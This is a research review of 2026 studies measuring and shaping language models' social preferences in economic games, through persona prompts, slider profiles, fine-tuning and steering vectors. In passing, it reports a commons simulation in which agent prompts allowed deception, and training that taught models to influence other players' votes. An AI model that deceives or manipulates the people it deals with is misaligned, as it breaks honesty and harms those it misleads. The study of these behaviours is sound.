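In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten models that anyone can download and run play a form of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they divide the pot that way. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a selfish A offers nothing.

Each model answered about 120 prompts, which differed in pot size, whether the model was asked for a reason, and the model's role. Some prompts addressed the model directly as a player. Others described the game in the third person and had the model act as Player A or advise Player A. The table gives the offers that the paper's regressions imply when the model isn't asked for a reason, as percentages of the pot.

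| Model | Advising Player A | Addressed as a player | Acting as Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |

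Most models offered close to half in at least one role. The size of the pot made almost no difference, and asking for a reason changed the offer by at most about six percentage points.

The role mattered much more. Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to offer almost nothing but offered nearly half when it played. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since an adviser is supposed to serve the client. It is harder to explain why Mistral Small 3.1 offered 16% when the prompt addressed it as a player and 44% when the prompt told it to act as Player A, since the position and payoffs were the same in both cases.

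Some of the models may have responded as if they were playing the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4's response justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Gemma 3's response described its offer as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Both reasons make sense in the ultimatum game, but in the game the models were given, Player A would have received the whole pot if the other player refused.

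As a check, Cook and colleagues also had the models play a game in which A divides the pot into two parts and B chooses which part to take. If A is selfish, it should split the pot evenly, and all the models they tested came close to an even split. But a model that always splits evenly would pass this check without understanding either game.

### How averse to inequality are they?

Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion to the offers. They swap Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, so their α is the aversion to having more than the other player. They report the estimates as logarithms. Converted back, this aversion is 1.48 for Phi 4 and 3.68 for OLMo 2. It is above 1 for every model they could estimate except Llama 4 Maverick, where it is 0.17. They could not estimate it for Gemma 3, which offered nothing every time.

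Taken literally, these are extraordinary numbers, since Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of 1 or more as implausible.

Cook and colleagues seem to have compared the models' aversion to having more than others with people's aversion to having less. They cite Nunnari and Pozzi's research for a human α with a logarithm of −0.86, or about 0.42. An earlier version of that research, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), gives a similar figure, 0.426, for aversion to having less. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled estimates from 40 articles and put people's average aversion to having more at 0.331 and their aversion to having less at 0.467. The correct figure for the comparison is 0.331, which makes the gap between models and people wider.

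The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who is ahead gains by giving whenever their aversion to having more than the other player is above 1/2. A player at 0.6 and a player at 6 therefore both do best by offering half, so a researcher can't distinguish them by their best offers.

The estimates therefore depend on how often a model makes some other offer. Cook and colleagues assume that random variation affects each choice, and they estimate its size along with the two aversions. A strong dislike of inequality with a lot of random variation can produce the same spread of offers as a weak dislike with little variation. For Phi 4, they estimate an aversion of 1.48 to having more, an aversion of 1.82 to having less, and random variation of 0.31. In their formula, values of about 0.71, 0 and 0.07 give every possible offer the same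 probability, so Phi 4's offers can't be used to tell which set is right. An experimenter would have to vary the cost of giving to find out, for example by doubling whatever A gives away.

The estimates don't follow the offers closely. Phi 4 Reasoning Plus offered less than Phi 4 on average, but its estimated aversion to having more is higher, at 2.02.

The offers do suggest that most of these models are more likely than people to split evenly. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) cites a review of human dictator games in which about 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

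### Does thinking first make a model less generous?

The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 received further training for mathematics and logic, and they work through a problem before answering. As advisers, they recommended offers of 30% and 35%, compared with 52% for the ordinary Phi 4. When addressed as players, they offered 36% and 34%, while the ordinary Phi 4 offered 54%. When prompted to act as Player A, all three offered between 44% and 47%.

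Reasoning was therefore associated with lower offers in two of the three roles. The extra training could be responsible instead, because it may have taught the models to treat such questions as problems with a correct answer. Cook and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison by asking the same model for an offer with and without a reason. Asking for a reason had little effect, but it is a weak test of reasoning because a model can choose an offer first and justify it afterwards.

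Ma also tested whether a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, would respond to personas and situations more as people do. It was no more human-like than the other models. This comparison is about which details change a model's giving, not how much it gives.

None of these comparisons turns reasoning on and off in a single model while holding everything else constant. They also involve giving tasks, in which the other player cannot respond. In a repeated social dilemma, reasoning might make a model cooperate more, because the model can account for possible retaliation by its partner.

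### Reframing, personas and steering

Cook and colleagues tried three ways of changing the offers. The first described the same payoffs as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer to sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount and keeps the position's full value if the buyer refuses. Offers fell towards zero, and those from both Llama 4 models reached zero.

People might respond the same way, because they have less reason to give money to a financial institution than to another player. A model could therefore have a stable social preference and still act differently here. Cook and colleagues also found that the new description led models away from what they had learned about dictator and ultimatum games, which supports the suspicion that some of the original offers came from memory. The method is also awkward for designers, because finding descriptions that worked took a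 lot of trial and error, and designers usually can't choose how an agent's situations will be described to it.

The second method was the persona prompt. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, each with a name, age, job, home town and short character sketch, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between personas accounted for 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models. Gemma 3 gave nothing without a persona but usually gave something with one, though less when the character had studied business, education or a technical subject.

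The other models mostly kept to near-equal splits but changed how they justified them. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, offered 45% and justified this balance as fitting her professional values.

The third method used steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that Cook and colleagues added or subtracted while the model ran. The vectors moved offers in the dictator game towards zero or towards half, depending on the sign, even though they had derived them from the currency version. Gemma 3 moved towards an even split only when the vectors were applied at extreme strengths.

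The personas may have had a weak effect partly because the prompts gave details such as a job and a home town, which don't show how much someone values money going to a stranger. The prompts left that preference unspecified. Ma's personas, which were given to models from 2024 such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, had the same limitation. They combined a random age, sex, education, income, occupation and personality type.

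Most of those models' choices clustered at giving nothing or half. Ma then checked whether each detail of the persona or situation changed giving in the direction found in human studies. The largest Llama 3.1 model matched the human direction on 10 of 14 factors, and GPT-4o matched it on only two. Higher income made some model families more generous and others less generous.

This tests whether a model can imitate people, and a designer who wants a generous agent may not mind if the model fails. Ma suggests that GPT-4o did badly partly because its developers had trained it to avoid stereotypes, which could keep it from making women or richer people more generous. The effects of the situation were more consistent across models than the effects of the giver's characteristics. Most models gave more to friends than to strangers, and eight of ten gave more to a stranger if they would meet afterwards.

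### Giving a model someone's slider answers

A more direct approach is to put the social preference itself in the prompt. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, did this with real people's answers to the slider measure. They switched off reasoning in eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba and compared them with people who had completed the measure and played the same games.

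The games were two versions of the centipede game, in which two players take turns either claiming most of a growing pot or passing. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. When a player claims it, that player gets three-quarters, the other player gets the rest, and the game ends.

| Move | Player | Payoffs from taking (player, other) | Weight needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (30, 10) | 0.20 |
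| 2 | B | (60, 20) | 0.43 |
| 3 | A | (90, 30) | 0.56 |
| 4 | B | (120, 40) | 0.64 |
| 5 | A | (150, 50) | 0.69 |
| 6 | B | (180, 60) | Depends on the ending |

The last column shows how much weight a player must put on the other's points to pass when they expect the other to take on the next move. The method is the one used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma. At move 1, for example, passing leaves A with 10 fewer points and B with 50 more, so the weight must exceed 0.20. This corresponds to an SVO angle of about 11°, and the required angle rises to about 35° at the fifth move.

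The two versions differ only in the payoffs if B passes at the sixth move. In the zero-end game both players then get nothing, and in the fair-end game each gets half the pot. In both versions, a selfish player who expects the other to be selfish takes at the first move, and the players share only 40 points.

Without a profile, the models played very differently from one another. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 nearly always took. GPT-5.1 passed at every move of the fair-end game, whereas GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third move onwards. Most models were also more predictable than people and played much the same way in both games, while people's play depended on the ending.

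Saponara and colleagues then added a profile to the prompt. They listed the six slider items with one person's answers, gave the resulting angle and the name of the type, and told the model that the choices in the game had to reflect these preferences. They repeated this for the 56 different sets of answers in the human sample and weighted the results by how many people had given each set. The model was the participant in one version of the prompt and an expert predicting the participant's choices in the other.

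The error was the average difference between the models' probability of taking at each move and people's. The profiles reduced it from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game. The average reduction per model was 36% in the fair-end game and 25% in the zero-end game.

The models also responded sensibly to the angle. They were less likely to take at higher angles, at every move except the last one of the zero-end game, where passing leaves both players with nothing and concern for the other player is therefore another reason to take. With a few exceptions, taking also became more likely as the game went on, as it should if passing requires more and more concern for the other player.

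Even so, most models remained far from human play. In the zero-end game, a player who tosses a coin at every move was closer to human play than all the models except Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the fair-end game, the coin-tossing player was closer than three of the eight models.

The coin is a stronger baseline than it seems, because a 50% chance of taking can never be off by more than 50 percentage points, while a model that always takes can be off by nearly 100. For the same reason, some of the improvement may have come from averaging. If 56 profiles lead a rigid model to take in some cases and pass in others, its average moves towards the middle, which is usually closer to people's average. The effect of the angle shows that the profiles did more than add noise, but the comparison covers only the whole group, so it can't show whether one person's slider answers help a model predict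 that person's moves.

A close match doesn't show that a model understood the game either. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the fair-end game, with an error of about 0.1. Yet it was one of three models that succeeded less than 23% of the time on the comprehension test from the human experiment, while most of the others succeeded more than 97%.

### Having a preference and acting one out

Saponara and colleagues also gave the slider to the models themselves, without a profile. The scores depended on details that shouldn't matter. Listing the nine options of each item in reverse order lowered the angle on average, although GPT-5.4's angle rose. Asking what a participant would choose usually produced a higher angle than asking the model to choose as a participant. With the options in the standard order, this change in wording alone moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial.

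On average, these scores had no detectable relationship with how the models played the centipede games. Saponara and colleagues conclude that a model can use someone else's social preference without having a stable one of its own, provided it has learned how people with that preference tend to act. Similarly, an economist who had read the research could make a fair guess at a stranger's moves from their slider answers, whether the economist was generous or selfish. The prompt that asks for an expert prediction gives the model the same task.

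The slider scores are weaker evidence that the models have no stable preferences. The models had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning, so a bias towards certain positions in a list could hide a real preference. With only eight models, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship between slider scores and play.

Each model kept roughly the same strategy in both games and under both kinds of prompt, so it had some kind of disposition in this setting, but the slider didn't measure it. A designer who wants to know how a model will behave in a social dilemma would therefore do better to test it in one than to rely on its questionnaire score.

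### When the instruction backfires

A short instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompt described the usual two suspects under interrogation, labelled the moves Option A and Option B, and listed the penalties. It also included a one-line persona, which in English was either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

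Qwen3 235B cooperated 7% of the time under the cooperative persona and 80% under the selfish one. Grok 4.20 also cooperated more when the prompt called it selfish, though the difference was smaller. In two other models, the size of the penalties determined which persona led to more cooperation. The table gives the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

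| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties in their game by the same number, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This should not affect a player who puts a fixed weight on the other player's outcome. Cooperating with a cooperator adds 2 to the player's own penalty and takes 8 off the other's, so it is worthwhile if that weight is above 1/4. If every penalty is a hundred times larger, the amounts become 200 and 800, and the threshold is still 1/4. Scale also makes no difference in Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. Yet Grok's overall cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91%, depending only on the scale.

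Han and colleagues think the reversal in Qwen and Grok most likely occurs because the story doesn't specify whom the suspect should cooperate with. A cooperative suspect could be loyal to the other suspect or helpful to the police. If Qwen interprets "cooperative" as helpful to the police, it is following the instruction, but the researchers count its choice as defection.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the story is the same at every scale, yet Claude and Gemini respond in the expected direction to large penalties and in the opposite direction to small ones. Payoffs below 1 are rare in ordinary text, which may make them harder for models to interpret. The way the numbers are written seems to matter less, since adding a third decimal place changed Gemini's cooperation by only about one percentage point.

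Saponara and colleagues' profiles avoid the ambiguity about the partner because they show how many points a person gave themselves and how many they gave the other participant. That may be why the models generally responded in the right direction. But only one of those models, GPT-5.4 Nano, appears in Han and colleagues' main study, and the games are different. Giving the same model both kinds of prompt in the same game would show whether numbers work better than words like "cooperative".

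Some models hardly react to a persona. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote 20 personas in Portuguese, including a forgiving craftswoman, a vengeful young man and a charmer interested only in profit. Four small models took on each persona in a repeated game with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Their partner, GPT-4.1 mini, had no persona.

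Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Phi 4 and Ministral 3B cooperated throughout most sessions, while two Gemma models varied their strategies more. The default tendency of Phi 4 and Ministral 3B to cooperate evidently outweighed many of the selfish or suspicious characters Leon and colleagues had written.

### One prosocial leader in a group

A prompt given to one agent can also affect how a whole group behaves. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of language models that harvest a shared resource. After each harvest, the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a fixed limit. The simulation lasts six cycles but ends early if the stock falls too low. Leaders propose a harvesting policy and report on how much everyone took, but each agent decides privately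 how much to harvest.

Ordinary members had neutral personas, while each leader's prompt gave it a social value orientation. Faulkner and colleagues drew the leader's angle at random from the range for its type. They took the boundaries between types from the slider but allowed angles from −45° to 90°, a wider range than people can score on the slider. Their altruists and competitors can therefore be more extreme than people with the same labels.

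The table shows the group's average total harvest when one leader stayed in charge throughout. The prompts in the first and third columns told the agents to be honest, and those in the second allowed deception.

| Leader | GPT-4o, 8 agents, honest | GPT-4o, 8 agents, deception allowed | GPT-4.1, 20 agents, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 182 | 192 | 137 |
| Prosocial | 221 | 197 | 173 |
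| Individualistic | 165 | 124 | 111 |
| Competitive | 101 | 100 | 105 |
| No leader | 118 | 118 | 100 |

Groups with competitive leaders did about as badly as groups with no leader. In the first setting, the leaders took an average of 35 units per cycle for themselves, and the resource usually collapsed after one cycle. With a full stock and average regrowth, the group could have sustained the resource if each of the eight agents had taken 6.25 units.

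Prosocial leaders did better than altruistic ones in all three settings, although the difference was negligible when the prompt allowed deception. Each figure comes from only ten runs. In the first setting, altruistic leaders took about 3 units per cycle and prosocial leaders took 4.9. Like the altruistic housemates, altruistic leaders left food that others did not necessarily eat. Their own small harvests explain only about a third of the difference in the group's total. The rest must come from what the other agents harvested and how long the resource lasted, so the leader's orientation seems to have affected the policies it persuaded the group to follow.

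Faulkner and colleagues also let the members elect a leader in each cycle from four candidates with different orientations. Across all the models and settings, groups with elections harvested 55% more than groups without a leader. Members usually voted for prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes.

The best mix of candidates was less predictable. When the GPT-4o prompts allowed deception, groups choosing from a mostly generous set harvested 199 units, compared with 122 for groups choosing from a mostly selfish one. In the larger GPT-4.1 groups the order reversed, with 117 units for the generous set and 207 for the selfish one. One possible reason is that the GPT-4.1 agents harvested very cautiously. Even their individualistic candidates took only about 2 units per cycle in these elections, so the more generous candidates may have led the group to harvest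 less than it safely could.

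## Can training or changes to internal activity set them?

Training and changes to internal activity can both make a language model more or less generous, and training can reverse some of its choices in the game used for training. In other games, the new behaviour appears only partly and sometimes contradicts the preference the designer intended.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of material. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters.

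### Training on worked examples

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model cooperated far more than people do and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Cooperation stayed high whether prompts described the model as self-interested or as moral, so they fine-tuned two versions of it, each on 400 worked examples from a single game.

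The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The model must say what it would do as first mover, as second mover after cooperation, and as second mover after defection. In one training example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. The example assumes that other players cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment: 33% of the time as first mover, 28% as second mover after cooperation, and 11% as second mover after defection.

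A self-interested player always defects as second mover, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. As first mover, it cooperates, because it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting. The training text shows these steps before the answer, so the model is trained on the calculation as well as the choice.

For the moral version, Lu and colleagues used a formula from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. Their *homo moralis* partly asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

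value of a strategy = (1 − κ) × expected own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. With the payoffs above and an equal chance of moving first or second, the formula ranks two strategies as follows.

| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both use it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, never return cooperation | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
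| Cooperate first, return cooperation | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

The moral agent therefore returns cooperation, although it gives up 1.5 points on average by doing so. It still defects against a defector. Two players using its strategy would never defect first, so the second part of the formula doesn't apply to responses to a first defection, and the agent acts on self-interest.

This is not a social value orientation, because the formula doesn't include the other player's payoff. Someone who put a fixed weight above 0.08 (about 4°) on the other player's points would cooperate even with the defector, since giving up 4 points would bring the other player 52. To distinguish the strategy they were teaching from such preferences, Lu and colleagues chose 80% of the examples so that pure altruism and inequity aversion would each lead to a different choice from that strategy.

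### From one game to others

The table compares the original model, the two trained versions and 112 people from the earlier experiment. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and the other player either returns part of it or keeps it all. In this version of the ultimatum game, the first player can offer only an equal or an unequal split.

| Choice | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | People |
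|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first mover | 97% | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| Return cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | 31% |
| Cooperate after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Trust game: invest | 97% | 100% | 99% | 44% |
| Trust game: return money | 95% | 55% | 88% | 33% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% | 91% |

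The self-interested version never returned cooperation in the game it was trained on. In the trust game, a player who has received an investment faces the same kind of choice, between an equal outcome and a larger payoff at the investor's expense. But there, this version returned the money more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, training made it less self-interested. Accepting an unequal split earned 15 to 40 points, and refusing left both players with 10, so a self-interested player should always accept. The trained model refused every 15-point offer.

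It also made a mistake in the game it was trained on, cooperating as first mover whatever the payoffs. For one set of payoffs, it cooperated even though its stated expectations implied that it would earn about 28 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer.

The moral version gives better evidence that a model can learn more than a fixed habit. In five of the six prisoner's dilemmas, it always cooperated when the other player had. In the sixth, where mutual cooperation produced a total of 90 points and one-sided defection produced 100, it did so only 32% of the time. Its formula favours this kind of exception, because a player who might end up in either role does better if everyone uses a strategy with the larger total. But the model's choices in the trust game didn't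 consistently fit the formula. In two versions, returning and keeping the money gave the same total, so self-interest should have led the model to keep it. The model returned the money 30% of the time in one version and every time in the other.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a formula that combines κ with inequity aversion, and found that both trained versions kept traces of GPT-4o's original preferences. The moral version's training examples imply a κ of 0.5 and no inequity aversion. Its choices implied a κ of 0.41 and an aversion to having more than the other player of 0.44, compared with 0.61 for the original GPT-4o. The self-interested version should have had zero for both, but its κ was 0.17 and its aversion to having more was 0.22.

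The largest departure from the formula came in a test very unlike the training game. Lu and colleagues had two copies of an agent set prices as rival sellers for 300 rounds, with three runs for each prompt. In a single round, self-interested sellers would each charge 1.47, while a price of 1.93 would maximize their joint profit.

| Agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing undercutting |
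|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues describe the moral agents' low prices as consistent with a Kantian preference, but the formula used in training predicts high prices. It counts only the seller's own profit, and each seller earns most when both charge 1.93. Under the experiment's demand formula, two sellers with a κ of 0.5 would each charge about 1.71 in a single round, well above the self-interested price. Low prices help customers, but the training examples gave no weight to anyone outside the game. The model may have learned a general association with being moral instead of the formula. The self-interested agents' high prices are easier to explain, because sellers who meet repeatedly can profit from not undercutting each other.

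A questionnaire about driverless cars produced a similar mismatch. The self-interested version reported no willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers when the scenario had it riding with a family member.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning can also fine-tune a language model, and then nobody has to write out the right answers. In work from 2024, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of four rewards:

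- The selfish reward was the model's own points.
- The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points.
- The deontological reward was a penalty for defecting against a partner who had cooperated on the previous move.
- The combined reward was the model's own points minus that penalty.

The utilitarian reward amounts to equal reward mixing, or an angle of 45°. The deontological reward, a penalty, isn't a social preference because it depends on what the model did to whom, not on what anyone received. Training only on that penalty gives a model no incentive to change how many points either player gets.

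The moral rewards led to cooperation. A model that had first learned to play selfishly also stopped using its selfish strategy when trained with these rewards. Some of what the models learned carried over to four other two-player, two-move games.

It is less clear how much the models had learned about other players' payoffs. The utilitarian model cooperated whatever its partner did. That is the right policy in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always raises the total payoff, but a model that had only learned to pick the cooperative move would play the same way. The two kinds of model would choose differently in games where the move called "cooperate" lowers the total. Tennant and colleagues also found failures when they swapped the move labels or the order of the payoff table, which suggests that the model had partly learned which label or position to choose.

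Zhiyu An and Wan Du make a broader version of this objection in *MoralReason* (2025). They argue that it is hard to show that the model has generalised when the training and test games are similar, and they criticise both Tennant's and Lu's teams for staying within specific games. An and Du reward the model's reasoning and test the model on moral scenarios outside the training set.

Later work has used larger models and other rewards. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) found that the effect of training persisted most clearly, though not completely, in the largest model when a prompt pushed against it. In the same experiments, very small models may have learned moral language instead of moral behaviour. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that models learned to influence other players' votes when the reward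 measured that influence directly.

A designer can also reward good results for both sides without fixing a weight on the partner's payoff. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains models in negotiation and similar games with a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to consider how its actions affect what others do later. The goal is for the agent to reach outcomes that benefit both sides without letting others exploit it. A fixed weight cannot guarantee this.

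Ordinary training can shift these tendencies even when nobody is trying to set them. Lu and colleagues gave their games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained mainly for technical reasoning. Both almost never cooperated, although the researchers had not trained either to be self-interested. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between companies' models and attributes the differences to training choices that no one designed to affect cooperation or currently monitors.

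### Building a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its internal activity for a given word or word fragment is a long list of numbers. To build a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on generous and selfish versions of a prompt, records the activity at the same layer, and subtracts one list from the other. What the two versions share largely cancels out, and the remainder is a direction from selfish to generous. The researcher then gives the model a neutral prompt and adds some multiple of that direction as it answers:

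steered activity = normal activity + strength × (generous activity − selfish activity)

A negative strength pushes the model towards the selfish side.

The raw difference may also reflect incidental wording. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effects of wording from their vector for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Their two prompts were identical except that one called the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one. The model then divided $100 with another player. It gave 49.1% under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. Zhang and colleagues measured giving by averaging the valid amounts among the model's ten most likely next tokens, weighted by probability.

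Zhang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often correspond to recognisable ideas. They scored each feature by how closely its direction matched the difference between the generous and selfish activity, then repeated this for eight more pairs of prompts that used other sums of money and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that ranked highly for all nine pairs and always pointed the same way. From these they selected the top 2,048, about 0.024% of the features in the whole model, which were most concentrated around layer 20 of 32.

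To see what these features had in common, they recorded which ones were active on reasoning problems and which on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. They found 328 features associated with reasoning and 327 with quick judgements. The rest were rarely active or not clearly associated with either.

### Does the vector change choices in other games?

A feature's activity can differ between two prompts without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. This lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points for the reasoning features, 1.0 for the quick-judgement features, and 0.6 for an equally large random set of the remaining candidates. The reverse replacement, under the selfish prompt, raised giving in a similar pattern.

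Features that promote words about dividing or keeping money, such as "split" and "zero", substantially affected giving, but those that promote emotional words, such as "sad" and "happy", had little effect.

Zhang and colleagues built their steering vector from the 655 features in the two groups and added it under the neutral prompt. Positive steering moved giving towards an equal split, while negative steering moved it towards zero. The vector also changed choices in games that were not used to build it. In a trust game where the money sent is tripled, the model normally invested 16.4% of its $100. Positive steering raised this to 43.2%, and negative steering lowered it to 2.8%. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected directions.

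A placebo test applied the vector to three short arithmetic puzzles, including one about the price of a bat and a ball. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't simply push every number up or down. But some of the features promote words like "50" and "split", which would hardly matter in a puzzle about a ball. A closer control would be a division in which nobody receives anything, such as dividing sand between two bins.

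The trust game also doesn't show why investment rose. Steering could have made the model more generous, more trusting or both. If the model sends $25 and gets nothing back, both players end up with $75, so a model that only wanted equality would have no reason to send $43 unless it expected some of the money back.

### Generous words and generous choices

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector without using any games. One language model wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping colleagues. Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered each under five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions. A third model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less. They averaged Qwen's internal activity over each whole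 answer, and the vector is the mean difference between the altruistic and non-altruistic answers at layer 20 of 28.

In the dictator game, Qwen gave an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3. It also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Its explanations changed along with its choices. The word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3 and almost never at 3. The word "kind" appeared about once per answer at 3.

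Steering away from altruism worked poorly. Qwen became slightly more selfish as the steering strength was lowered to −2, but at more negative strengths its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. At extreme strengths in either direction, its answers became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

A steered model's writing can also be a poor guide to its choices. In a game where the model has cost another player $100 and can make amends, its altruism rating tripled as the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, but the amount it paid rose by only half. The mismatch was sharper with a forgiveness vector built in the same way. In a trust game after a betrayal, the model wrote more about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, often around $30 as a careful first step. The rating model scored these answers as more forgiving. The steered model's choices also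 became less forgiving in games about costly punishment and choosing a partner.

GPT-4.1 mini both selected the answers used to build the vectors and judged the results, which further weakens these ratings. The dollar amounts are more informative, although the same model extracted them from the text.

Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expected altruism, using scenarios about how others would treat the model. They then asked Qwen to predict what another player would give it. The expectation vector changed these predictions more than the altruism vector did, so the model's own altruism and the altruism it expects from others are partly separate inside it, though steering for one may also change the other. Like a person, a model could cooperate more because it cares more about its partner or because it is more confident that its partner will cooperate. Steering with both vectors in the same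 social dilemma would help to distinguish these two causes.

### One scale or several?

In the dictator game, Llama's giving rose steadily with the strength of the steering vector, as did the offers of some models in the Federal Reserve study. Steering strength therefore seems to offer a single scale like the SVO angle, but an increase in giving between nothing and half could reflect greater altruism or only a stronger preference for equality.

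Other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering moved Llama towards equality. Positive steering raised the lowest offer Llama would accept in the ultimatum game, which fits a dislike of having less than others. A player who cares more about the other's payoff should accept lower offers, because a refusal leaves both with nothing. Steering also increased giving in a version of the dictator game where the recipient got only 25 cents of each dollar. A player who puts a fixed weight on the other's money would give in this game only if that weight were above 4 (76°). An inequity-averse player would give if their aversion to having more were above 0.8, since each dollar given narrows the gap by $1.25. Both results make sense if the vector runs from selfishness to equal splits. The original prompts covered that same range, since "generous" led Llama to give only 49.1%.

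Sun and Zhang give a different reason to doubt that altruism and selfishness lie on a single scale. They suggest that the two may lie in different directions inside Qwen, so that subtracting one doesn't produce the other. But Llama did become more selfish under negative steering. The difference may come from how the two teams built their vectors. Llama gave less than half as much under the selfish prompt as it did by default, so its vector included a shift towards selfishness. Qwen answered much the same with the non-altruistic instructions as with none, so its vector mostly ran from the default towards altruism. Reversing that vector would then push Qwen away from its default in a direction that wasn't derived from selfish answers. A researcher could test this by building a separate vector from Qwen's default to a clearly selfish condition and checking whether it points in the opposite direction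 to the altruism vector.

Designers can use more than one scale. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds a separate vector for each basic human value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, and adds two together when a person's profile calls for both. A designer of social preferences could similarly use separate vectors for concern about others' payoffs, dislike of inequality and expectations of others. The partial overlap Sun and Zhang found suggests these controls wouldn't be fully independent.

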